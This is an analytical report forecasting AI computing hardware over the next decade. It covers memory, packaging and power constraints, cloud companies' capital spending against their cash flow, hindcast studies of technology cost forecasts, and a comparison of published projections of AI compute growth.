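More of these expansions ended because customers ran out than because factories couldn't keep up. Smartphone sales levelled off at just under 1.5 billion a year in 2016, when most likely buyers already had one. American car sales reached about 4.5 million in 1929, then fell to 1.1 million by 1932 as the Depression cut incomes. Electric cars and solar power were still growing in 2024.

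Annual solar installations also grew much faster than spending on them. The world installed about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and more than 450 in 2024, but total spending rose only three- or fourfold because the cost per watt fell so far. AI capacity has relied more on higher spending, so its growth depends more on buyers' finances.

### Factories, packaging and memory

AI computing still has plenty of customers. *Data Insights* reports Epoch AI's estimate that spending on computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

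Epoch AI concludes that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the main limits on the output of AI chips in 2025. A leading AI chip needs both, as well as a processor, which the packaging connects to the memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory and packaging that year, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production.

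AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Three more doublings would raise their share of today's production from 12 percent to nearly all of it. But they can get more packaging and high-bandwidth memory only as fast as suppliers add capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* nevertheless describes all three parts, including processors, as in tight supply since 2023. Processors could be scarce despite AI companies' small share if other customers have already reserved most of the production.

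Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's component data. Using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. It grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. If it keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, each packaged wafer must provide about a third more computing power every year for AI capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year.

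Memory production may be harder to expand. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as an emerging "binding constraint" and notes that Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM. The market for high-bandwidth memory nearly doubled from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but some of that increase may reflect higher prices. Memory makers can also move production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, which makes ordinary memory scarcer. Total DRAM shipments have so far barely grown during the current shortage, despite high prices.

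### Electric power

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. This assumes that cooling, networking and other equipment raise the total to 2.5 times the chips' own power use. If that equipment roughly doubled the chips' power use instead, as *AI Chip Sales* suggests, the total would be about 24 gigawatts. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put New York City's average electricity use at 5.7 gigawatts, so the chips would need about as much power as four or five such cities.

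Better chips slow the growth in demand for power but are far from stopping it. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 percent, power use grows about 1.8-fold. Starting from 24 to 30 gigawatts, that would add roughly 20 to 24 gigawatts in a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, so about 70 percent of its growth, in log terms, has come from drawing more power.

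Power stations take much longer to build than datacenters. Berg and Ho report that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, whereas past power plants of more than 3 gigawatts took around five years. They still think power would not stop a government-backed American project that needed 7.4 gigawatts, because 8.8 gigawatts of newly planned gas-fired capacity was due in 2027 and the government could also requisition electricity from existing plants. But at the current pace, that planned capacity would cover less than half of one year's growth in the power demand of AI chips worldwide. A power shortage seems unlikely to halt the expansion suddenly, since companies can build many smaller plants, but it could easily delay the use of finished chips.

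### Can the buyers keep paying?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the expansion. Epoch AI found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, their capital spending grew about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew about 23 percent. If those trends continued, their combined capital spending would begin to exceed their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date shifts by about a quarter either way depending on when the fitted trend begins.

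Once capital spending overtakes cash flow, the ratio of spending to cash flow would keep rising by about 38% a year (1.70/1.23). Two years later, the companies would be investing about $1.90 for every dollar of cash flow. They would have to use up savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

Some of this pressure had appeared by mid-2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30 percent. Analysts raised their forecasts of 2026 AI capital spending from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. FactSet (2026) finds that the five companies are increasingly using debt, new shares and leasing. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling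 shares.

The expansion can continue past this point. All five companies still had growing profits, because accountants spread the cost of a datacenter over its working life. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's experience shows that investors will fund a fast-growing AI company well beyond its current profits, but it is weaker evidence about how they would respond if revenue growth slowed. If lenders became more cautious, companies could keep spending from their cash flow but might have to cut the spending they fund by borrowing.

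Investment in computing infrastructure is already large relative to the US economy. *AI data centers* reports that it reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, gets about 2 percent by comparing the five companies' total capital spending with US output, but that total includes spending abroad and on things other than AI. Even 1.4 percent is well above the peak shares that Berg and Ho give for the Manhattan Project (0.4 percent) and for NASA during the Apollo programme (0.8 percent).

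Wartime aircraft production shows that a country can devote a larger share of its economy to one industry, at least for a few years. The American government achieved this through taxes, public borrowing and limits on civilian production, none of which are available to AI companies. AI infrastructure's share would have to double about two and a half times from 1.4 percent to match the aircraft industry's share in 1944. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that a large acceleration in chip production would now require dramatic economic changes.

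Slower spending growth would lengthen the doubling time but not stop capacity from growing. If spending on chips grew only as fast as the five companies' cash flow, at 23 percent a year, and performance per dollar kept growing 49 percent a year, capacity sold would grow about 1.8-fold a year and double every 14 months instead of every nine.

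## How accurate are forecasts that extend a past rate?

Extending a technology's past rate of improvement for ten years typically gives a cost that is wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Researchers measured this with hindcasts, in which they forecast from data up to a past date and compare the result with what followed. That error would be small for transistors, whose cost fell about 150-fold per decade, but for a technology whose cost halves in ten years, it is more than half of the expected change on a log scale. Forecasts for fast-improving technologies tend to have larger errors, though.

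### A contest between six laws

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies from the Santa Fe cost data, each with 10 to 39 years of records. In the formulas below, t is the year, q is that year's production, x is all production to date, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each technology.

| Law | Log of cost | What drives progress |
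|---|---|---|
| Moore | a·t + b | Time |
| Wright | a·log x + b | Experience |
| Wright, lagged | a·log(x − q) + b | Experience before the current year |
| Goddard | a·log q + b | Economies of scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b | Scale and experience |
| Nordhaus | a·t + c·log x + b | Time and experience |

To score a law, they chose a past year, fitted the law to earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year. The error was the log of the actual cost minus the log of the forecast, so forecasts of double and half the actual cost had errors of the same size. They dropped Nordhaus's law because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, a sign of overfitting. The other five laws produced 37,745 errors.

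The square root of the error grew in a nearly straight line with the number of years ahead:

√|error| ≈ 0.17 + 0.025 × years ahead

The errors are in base-10 logs, so this line implies that a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was almost as accurate and did worse mainly at long horizons. Goddard's law was the least accurate at short horizons.

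The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, and all four improve slowly. Moore's law and Wright's law were nearly equally accurate because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry, which makes the two laws predict the same thing. The comparison somewhat favoured Wright's law, which forecasts the cost at a given level of production, because a real forecaster would also have to predict production.

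Nagy and colleagues also made a forecast that is now old enough to check. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put industrial-scale solar at two-thirds of the home cost, or about 2.3 cents in 2025. IRENA's 2025 figure for large plants is 4.4 cents, nearly twice as much, though inflation since the forecast explains part of the gap. The gap is smaller than the roughly threefold error that Nagy and colleagues expected for 2025.

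### How errors build up

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the log of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed drift plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the technology's log rate, and the shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so they accumulate. In the straight-line fits that Nagy and colleagues used, an unusually expensive year is a temporary deviation, and the forecast returns to the old line at once. Solar prices had risen shortly before 2009, so the straight-line forecast for the following year started with a sharp drop. Farmer and Lafond found their own model more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

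This difference affects any 2026 forecast for AI chips. If shocks are permanent, the forecast should start from current prices, including the effect of the memory shortage. If they are temporary, it should start from the earlier trend.

A forecast in Farmer and Lafond's method takes three steps:

1. Average the yearly changes in log cost over the last m years to estimate μ. The changes in between cancel, so only the first and last costs matter.
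2. Multiply the estimate by t, the number of years ahead.
3. Add the result to the latest log cost.

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive or because the estimate of μ was off. The variance of the error combines both:

variance = K² · A, where A = t + t²/m

The t in A comes from t future shocks, each with variance K², which no amount of past data can remove. The t²/m comes from error in the estimate of μ. That estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimate's error by t, which multiplies its variance by t².

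For a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, A is 10 + 20 = 30, so two-thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the true rate. With 30 years of data, A falls to about 13, and most of the variance comes from future shocks.

### What 6,391 hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on their 53 technologies. To make as many forecasts as possible, they estimated μ and K from only five yearly changes at a time. They forecast up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 hindcasts, and divided each error by the size the formula predicted. If the model is right, the scaled errors for all technologies and forecast horizons should follow the same Student's t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails that allow for the uncertainty in estimating K from so little data.

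The errors grew with time at the pace the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The reason seems to be that shocks persist: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, the errors matched the predicted distribution well enough to pass their statistical tests. For long records and horizons, the correction multiplies the variance by about

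(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) ≈ 1.9

so a typical error is about 1.4 times as large as the simple formula gives.

They chose θ = 0.63 because it fits the forecast errors. Their direct estimates of θ from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value because it makes the predicted errors too small. The higher value may therefore be making up for something the model lacks, such as rates that change over time. It is still safer to use because it reproduces the errors that forecasters would have made.

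At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was too small to distinguish from chance, so on this evidence a ten-year forecast needs no correction for it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, however, describes a 2021 comparison of six energy technologies in which expert forecasts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

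Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased m, the length of history used, from 4 to 16 years. They shrank about as much as expected if each technology's rate is stable. Forecasters should therefore prefer a long record to a recent burst. This is a reason not to rely on Epoch AI's twelve quarters of chip data alone when Del Sozzo and colleagues offer 18 years.

The review also describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the later counts, up to 2018, fell inside their prediction intervals. But four years is a short test, and transistor counts don't measure price.

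### Faster technologies are less predictable

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with higher rates of improvement also have larger shocks:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × log rate

This line accounts for 87 percent of the variation in K among the 53 technologies. The paper reports no prior reason to expect this relationship, but suggests that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

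The corrected formula, applied to their figures for four technologies, gives the expected error of a ten-year forecast for each. The error is one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within it.

| Technology | K | Expected fall in cost over ten years | Error | Range of halving times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 148-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.1–1.8 years |
| DRAM | 0.38 | 90-fold | 6.2-fold | 1.1–2.6 years |
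| Solar modules | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.1-fold | 4–25 years |
| Milk | 0.02 | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold | 24–63 years |

The future cost of milk is easy to predict because it hardly changes, but its halving time is uncertain by a factor of more than two. The future cost of transistors is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, but their halving time stays under two years. So the costs of fast-improving technologies are harder to predict, but the uncertainty in their rates of improvement is often smaller relative to the rates themselves. Solar modules have the widest range of halving times because their shocks have been large compared with their rate of improvement.

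### Does it help to know future production?

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law on 51 technologies. They assumed that forecasters knew future production exactly, which gave Wright's law a large advantage, but its forecasts were still only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. When forecasts from one law overestimated progress, those from the other usually did too.

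Their error formula explains why:

variance = σ² · [t + (t²/m) · r_f² / (s² + r_p²)]

Here σ measures the shocks to cost that production does not explain, r_p and r_f are the past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and s measures how much the past rate varied. If production keeps growing steadily at its old rate, s is zero and r_f equals r_p, so the fraction is 1 and the bracket reduces to A. Wright's law gains an advantage only if growth in cumulative production has varied a lot, because that variation makes it easier to see how cost responds to production. In practice, cumulative production grows too smoothly to provide this advantage.

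An earlier study by Alberth found Wright's law vastly superior. Alberth measured forecast horizons in doublings of production rather than in years, which may partly explain the disagreement.

For solar modules, the two laws gave almost identical forecasts, with cost falling at a log rate of 12.1 percent a year, as long as production kept growing at 32 percent. If production slowed sharply, Wright's law would predict a slower fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate as before. Past data contain few such cases, so the laws' similar results do not show that chip prices would keep falling at the same rate if AI spending stalled.

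### How far can the hindcasts be trusted?

Most of the cost records are short, and the 6,391 hindcasts overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent forecasts would. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond used their model to simulate many datasets of the same size and compared the real errors with the simulated ones. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time removing about half the technologies at random, and the errors grew in the same way. These checks show that a few unusual technologies did not produce the result, but Farmer and Lafond say the records are too short to tell whether the model is correct.

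The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond looked at each technology's full record to decide which 13 to exclude, so their hindcasts use information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. They reply that they wanted to study technologies that improve. But leaving out cases such as nuclear electricity, whose cost rose 13 percent a year in their data, makes the errors look smaller than a forecaster of new technologies should expect. Lafond and colleagues concede that their sample probably has a strong bias too. Relying on experts instead is not safe either, since Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

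Trends can also break, and the model has no term for breaks. Farmer and Lafond answer that their data contain several clear breaks, so the measured errors already include the effect of breaks, and that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Hard disks provide a test of this reply. In Farmer and Lafond's data, disk prices fell at a log rate of 58 percent a year, with a K of 0.32. Extending that rate from 2004 to 2014 predicts a 330-fold fall in the price of a gigabyte. By Byrne's figures, the price fell about 21-fold, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 16. But the corrected formula gives this forecast a standard deviation of 5.3-fold, so the miss is only about 1.6 standard deviations. Under the model, a shortfall at least that large has about a one in twenty chance.

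The reply therefore holds up, but only because the model's range is wide enough to include the disk slowdown. Two standard deviations either way run from a 12-fold fall to a fall of more than 9,000-fold.

### Past forecasts of AI hardware

Forecasters have also made predictions about AI chips for specific dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated in a draft report, known as Biological Anchors, when AI developers could afford enough computing power to match human abilities. Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years. As Epoch AI notes, this was shorter than the doubling time of three to four years that Cotra gave for 2008 to 2018, so the forecast did not simply extend the latest trend.

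Cotra's forecast was still somewhat too slow. A doubling time of 2.5 years gives a fourfold gain in five years, while the two-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured gives 5.7-fold and Epoch AI's 1.7 years gives 7.7-fold. The forecast gain was therefore too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. That is smaller than the expected error under Farmer and Lafond's formula, which is about 2.3-fold for a forecaster with ten years of data on a technology improving at Cotra's rate.

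Cotra's forecast looks more accurate when individual chips are compared. Epoch AI measures price-performance relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. On that scale, NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, scored 0.63 in early 2023, and the 2025 GB300 scores 2.3. That is a 3.7-fold gain in about five years, or a doubling time of 2.7 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also says that Cotra came close on both price-performance and spending. Cotra's median date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks much too late, mainly because the forecast assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when efficiency in fact tripled each year. The essay also quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra used single values for the main rates instead of ranges, a criticism that applies to the hardware part of the forecast.

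Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected in 2022 that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses data on nearly 2,000 GPUs to relate 32-bit speed to transistor size and the number of cores. It extends both trends until transistors reach a physical size limit, which they place mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and then until cores cannot use any fewer transistors. In 1,000 simulations, the median dates for these two limits were 2030 and 2033.

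It is too early to tell whether performance will plateau as predicted, because NVIDIA's B200 is still just below the predicted ceiling of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. But the projection was a poor guide to AI performance from the start because it left out Tensor Cores. With them, the H100 reached about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision in 2022.

The projection also gives a price-performance limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming that a chip runs for three years. This appears to be a mistake. A chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 10²² operations in three years, so the figure would be right only if the chip cost one dollar.

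The most detailed forecast of quantity is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2025, Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and the chip area produced to grow 1.65-fold a year.

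Dean's forecast of growth in 2025 was too low. It had the stock growing 2.1-fold and new production 2.2-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled and new capacity grew 2.7-fold. Dean assumed that packaging and memory capacity would double each year, but subtracted about a sixth because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging capacity nearly doubled, so that subtraction may have been a mistake.

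Dean forecast the total stock much more accurately than its growth. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts more than 15 million. The forecast underestimated the growth rate but overestimated the starting stock. If the stock tripled to about 15 million, it began the year at about 5 million, not Dean's 8.5 million. If it grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will end the year at about 39 million, close to Dean's 40 million.

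Dean forecast that the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent would fall from $40,000 to $25,000 in 2025, a 1.6-fold gain in performance per dollar. Epoch AI found a 1.9-fold gain for the chips alone, though this counts the GB300's 4-bit speed. The largest error was in electricity. Dean expected AI datacenters to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but the chips sold by the end of the year would need 24 to 30.

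Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project now expects slower growth to 2030 than it did in 2025, even though its forecast for the first year was too low.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Doubling time of performance per dollar | 2.5 years | 1.7–2.0 years on fitted trends |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 32-bit speed of one chip | Plateau in 2027–2035 | Too early to score |
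| Dean, 2025 | Growth in world stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| | World stock at end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | More than 15 million |
| | Gain per dollar in 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold, chips only |
| | Power needed in 2025 | 15 GW | 24–30 GW |

Cotra's forecast of price-performance was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 after five years, while Dean's forecast of the growth of the stock was off by a factor of 1.4 after one year. Quantity is harder to forecast because it also depends on how much buyers spend, which can change much faster than chip technology.

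## What do the base rates imply for AI hardware over the next ten years?

A dollar will probably buy about 17 times as much AI computing in 2036 as it does in 2026, or 31 times as much if chips keep improving at their average rate since 2007. Past forecasts of this kind have missed by so much that the real gain could be anywhere from twofold to well over a hundredfold. The world's computing capacity will probably grow by more than computing per dollar because buyers also spend more each year, but spending can't grow fast enough to keep capacity doubling every nine months. These forecasts assume that people will keep doing most chip research, and AI may change that.

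### Which rate should the forecast use?

| Reference class | Years to double (or halve, for costs) | Gain per dollar over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 53 technologies, cost | 10 | 2-fold |
| Hard disks since 2012, cost per gigabyte | 5.0 | 4-fold |
| NVIDIA datacenter chips, without the gains from 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| Best GPU at each date, 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 10-fold |
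| 470 GPU models, 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 17-fold |
| NVIDIA datacenter chips, 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 31-fold |
| AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 54-fold |

The median technology deserves almost no weight, because an ordinary technology could not improve as fast as chips for 18 years by chance. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line relating how fast a technology's cost falls to how much that rate varies from year to year. A technology on that line whose cost falls 7 percent a year has yearly shocks of about 7 percent. Even if those shocks tend to persist, its average rate over 18 years would have a standard deviation of only about 2.4 percentage points. NVIDIA's chips averaged a log rate of 34 percent over 18 years, which is more than ten standard deviations above 7 percent.

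A technology that improves quickly can still slow to an ordinary rate, as hard disks nearly did. The disk row, which shows a fourfold gain, is therefore the more useful warning.

Averaging the classes would hide this distinction. The gains for the median technology and the last three rows average 26-fold, or about 15-fold if we average their log rates instead. Neither average means much, because three of the four figures measure overlapping sets of chips. Both averages therefore count much of the same evidence three times, and adding another GPU study would raise them further. The average log rate, 27 percent a year, also falls in the wide gap between ordinary and fast technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data.

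Among the chip records, the 54-fold figure rests on the least evidence. It covers twelve quarters and little more than one change of chip generation, and it counts the newest chips at their 4-bit speed. The two GPU samples cover 15 years but include many gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found that the best GPU available at each date improved more slowly than GPUs in general, which suggests that buyers who insist on the fastest chip see smaller gains in performance per dollar.

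The record of NVIDIA's datacenter chips deserves the most weight because it is the longest for the product AI companies buy. Performance per dollar doubled about nine times in 18 years, but this needs a large correction because roughly 3.3 of those doublings came from adding 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores. Without those 3.3 doublings, performance per dollar would have doubled every 3.2 years, which is about a ninefold gain over ten years.

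Leaving out those gains would be too pessimistic, since engineers will presumably think of something else. Assuming an equally valuable invention every decade or two would be optimistic, because number formats can get almost no shorter. If new ideas contribute half as much as those two did, performance per dollar will double every 2.4 or 2.5 years and rise about 17-fold in ten years. The broad sample of GPUs gives the same figure, though partly by coincidence.

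These gains are for NVIDIA's datacenter chips and are measured in current dollars. If general inflation is 2.5 percent a year, a 17-fold gain becomes about 22-fold in constant dollars, and a 31-fold gain becomes about 40-fold.

### How far off could it be?

Farmer and Lafond's error formula puts a range around any of these figures, given a log rate, the number of years of data m, and the standard deviation of the yearly shocks K. For the fast recent rate for AI chips, a log rate of 0.40, the line relating volatility to speed gives a K of about 0.32. This example assumes ten years of data, so m is 10.

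1. Over five years, the expected log gain is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0, which is about 7-fold.
2. The variance of the error is K² × (5 + 5²/10), or K² × 7.5, so the standard deviation is about 0.89.
3. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, or 1.46 in logs, which is a factor of 4.3.

Performance per dollar would therefore rise 1.7-fold to 32-fold in five years. This range assumes ten years of data, but the series for AI chips covers only three. With m = 3, the range widens to between almost no gain and a 52-fold gain.

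The value of K is a guess based on other technologies. Epoch AI gives two yearly changes that allow a rough check. Chips bought in 2024 provided 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 provided 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. In logs, these changes have a standard deviation of 0.31, which is encouragingly close to 0.32, but two numbers can't establish how volatile a technology is.

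The 38 years of transistor data give a lower K of 0.24, but the calculation above leaves out Farmer and Lafond's correction for persistent shocks. The following ranges show the effect of using the lower K and adding the correction.

| K | Do shocks carry over? | 90 percent range after five years | 90 percent range after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | No | 1.7- to 32-fold | 5- to 590-fold |
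| 0.32 | Yes | 1.1- to 49-fold | 2- to 1,300-fold |
| 0.24 | No | 2.5- to 22-fold | 9- to 320-fold |
| 0.24 | Yes | 1.8- to 30-fold | 5- to 570-fold |

The middle of each range is about 7-fold after five years and 55-fold after ten. Using the transistor's K narrows the range, and allowing shocks to persist widens it again by about as much.

The same method gives a range for the 17-fold forecast. At that slower rate, the line relating speed to volatility also gives a K of 0.24, and the record is 18 years long. If shocks persist, the gain has a two-thirds chance of being between 5-fold and 60-fold, and a 90 percent chance of being between 2-fold and about 140-fold.

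The low end of that range is more believable than the high end. A 140-fold gain needs seven doublings in ten years, while the industry's density roadmap offers fewer than three, so nearly every other source of improvement would have to succeed too. A four- or fivefold gain only requires progress in chips to slow as much as it did in disks or desktop processors. The formula does not account for physics, and the physical evidence is a reason to trim the top of the range more than the bottom.

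Measured progress also depends on the starting price. If the memory shortage ends, the gain measured from late 2026, during the shortage, will be larger than the gain measured from 2025.

### How much computing capacity will that buy?

The capacity sold in a year is the amount buyers spend multiplied by performance per dollar. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data, and spending has been growing about 70 percent a year. The table shows how yearly sales of capacity would change between 2025 and 2035 under different spending paths.

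| Growth in spending | Spending in 2035 | Capacity sold, if performance per dollar rises 17-fold | Capacity sold, if it rises 31-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2 trillion | 17-fold | 31-fold |
| 10% a year | $0.5 trillion | 43-fold | 81-fold |
| 23% a year | $1.6 trillion | 130-fold | 250-fold |
| 70% for three years, then 10% | $1.9 trillion | 160-fold | 300-fold |
| 70% a year throughout | $40 trillion | 3,400-fold | 6,300-fold |

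The last row extends the present trend. That outcome is implausible unless AI itself makes the economy much larger, because the chips, not counting buildings or electricity, would cost about a third of what the world now produces in a year.

Growth of 23 percent a year matches the recent growth in operating cash flow at the five large cloud companies, and the fourth path assumes the boom continues for three more years before spending growth falls to 10 percent. On both paths, capacity sales reach 130 to 300 times their 2025 level. They would double about every 15 to 17 months on average instead of every nine, with most of the faster doublings at the start.

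Even these middle paths would require a lot of electricity. Energy per operation has halved every 2.6 years since 2020. At that rate, chips would be 14 times as efficient in ten years, and those sold in 2035 would need roughly 9 to 20 times as much power as those sold in 2025, or 150 to 400 gigawatts. This would add the average consumption of about 26 to 70 New York Cities in one year. Limited power supply could therefore keep capacity below these paths even if buyers had the money.

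In these rows, spending and chip progress are also independent. A stall in spending would probably slow chip progress too, so the slow spending paths fit better with slow progress per dollar. But weak demand could force NVIDIA to cut its large margins, which would give buyers a one-time gain in performance per dollar.

### How do published projections compare?

Published projections agree fairly well about the next year but very little about the next ten. Dean forecast 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports 15 million at the beginning of 2026. To reach Dean's figure, the stock would have to grow 2.6-fold a year, the same as its latest measured pace.

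Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on a forecasting website, has a lower estimate of 64.8 million H100-equivalents, which requires growth of about 2.1-fold a year from the same starting point. If the stock reaches 39 million by the end of 2026, as it will at the latest pace, the estimate implies sales of about 26 million in 2027, hardly more than the 24 million sold in 2026. Only three people had contributed forecasts, so the estimate is weak evidence of what informed forecasters in general expect.

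*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) assumes that the computing power available for running AI models keeps growing 2.5-fold a year for a decade, or about 10,000-fold in all. It bases this rate on the growth in the stock of NVIDIA chips since 2019 and the revenue of AI companies. It puts the improvement in performance per dollar at about 1.35-fold a year, which compounds to only 20-fold over the decade. To make up the difference, annual spending on chips would have to grow almost 500-fold from its 2025 level, to nearly $100 trillion, which is close to the entire output of today's world economy.

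MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause an enormous industrial expansion, so the assumption may be consistent with the rest of their argument. But it is not a cautious extrapolation of present trends. A forecaster who doubts the expansion should expect 130- to 300-fold growth rather than 10,000-fold.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay from 2025, comes close to the opposite extreme. It tracks the largest system used to train a single model, from about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to a planned 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in raw computing power, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such a system has been rising 2.35-fold a year, and at that rate would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the 2028 figure as borderline plausible and the 2030 figure as impossible unless AI becomes far more capable by then.

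Once spending on the largest system stops growing, its computing power can grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which the essay puts at 1.4-fold a year. The computing power of training systems may grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that gain at the slower rate would take until about 2050. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that the slowdown will start a little earlier, with training systems reaching 2 gigawatts in 2028 instead of the 5 gigawatts on trend, and 5 gigawatts between 2029 and 2031.

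Readers of the first essay thought it exaggerated the slowdown. One modelled supply instead of spending and estimated that if chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of chip area grows 1.2-fold, total performance grows about 1.56-fold a year, or 85-fold in a decade. Another expected heavy research spending and falling NVIDIA margins to make performance per dollar improve unusually fast until 2030. The author replied that even removing all the avoidable margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60 percent, equivalent to less than three years of progress at the slower pace.

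| Projection | What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Capacity for running models, over a decade | 2.5-fold |
| Dean | World stock, to the end of 2027 | 2.25-fold |
| Metaculus | World stock, to the start of 2028 | about 2.1-fold |
| Middle spending paths above | Capacity sold, 2025–2035 | 1.6- to 1.8-fold |
| Supply model by a reader of the essay | World production of capacity, in the longer run | 1.56-fold |
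| *Slowdown After 2028* | Largest training system, after spending levels off | 1.4-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different periods. Growth above twofold a year is reasonable for the next year or two, while buyers can still increase their spending quickly. For the years after 2030, the evidence on spending favours growth of 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The middle paths are higher than that because they average the fast years with the slow ones.

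All of these projections are for peak speed. Useful capacity could grow faster than any of them for a while, as it recently has for running AI agents.

### When would AI research speed up chip progress?

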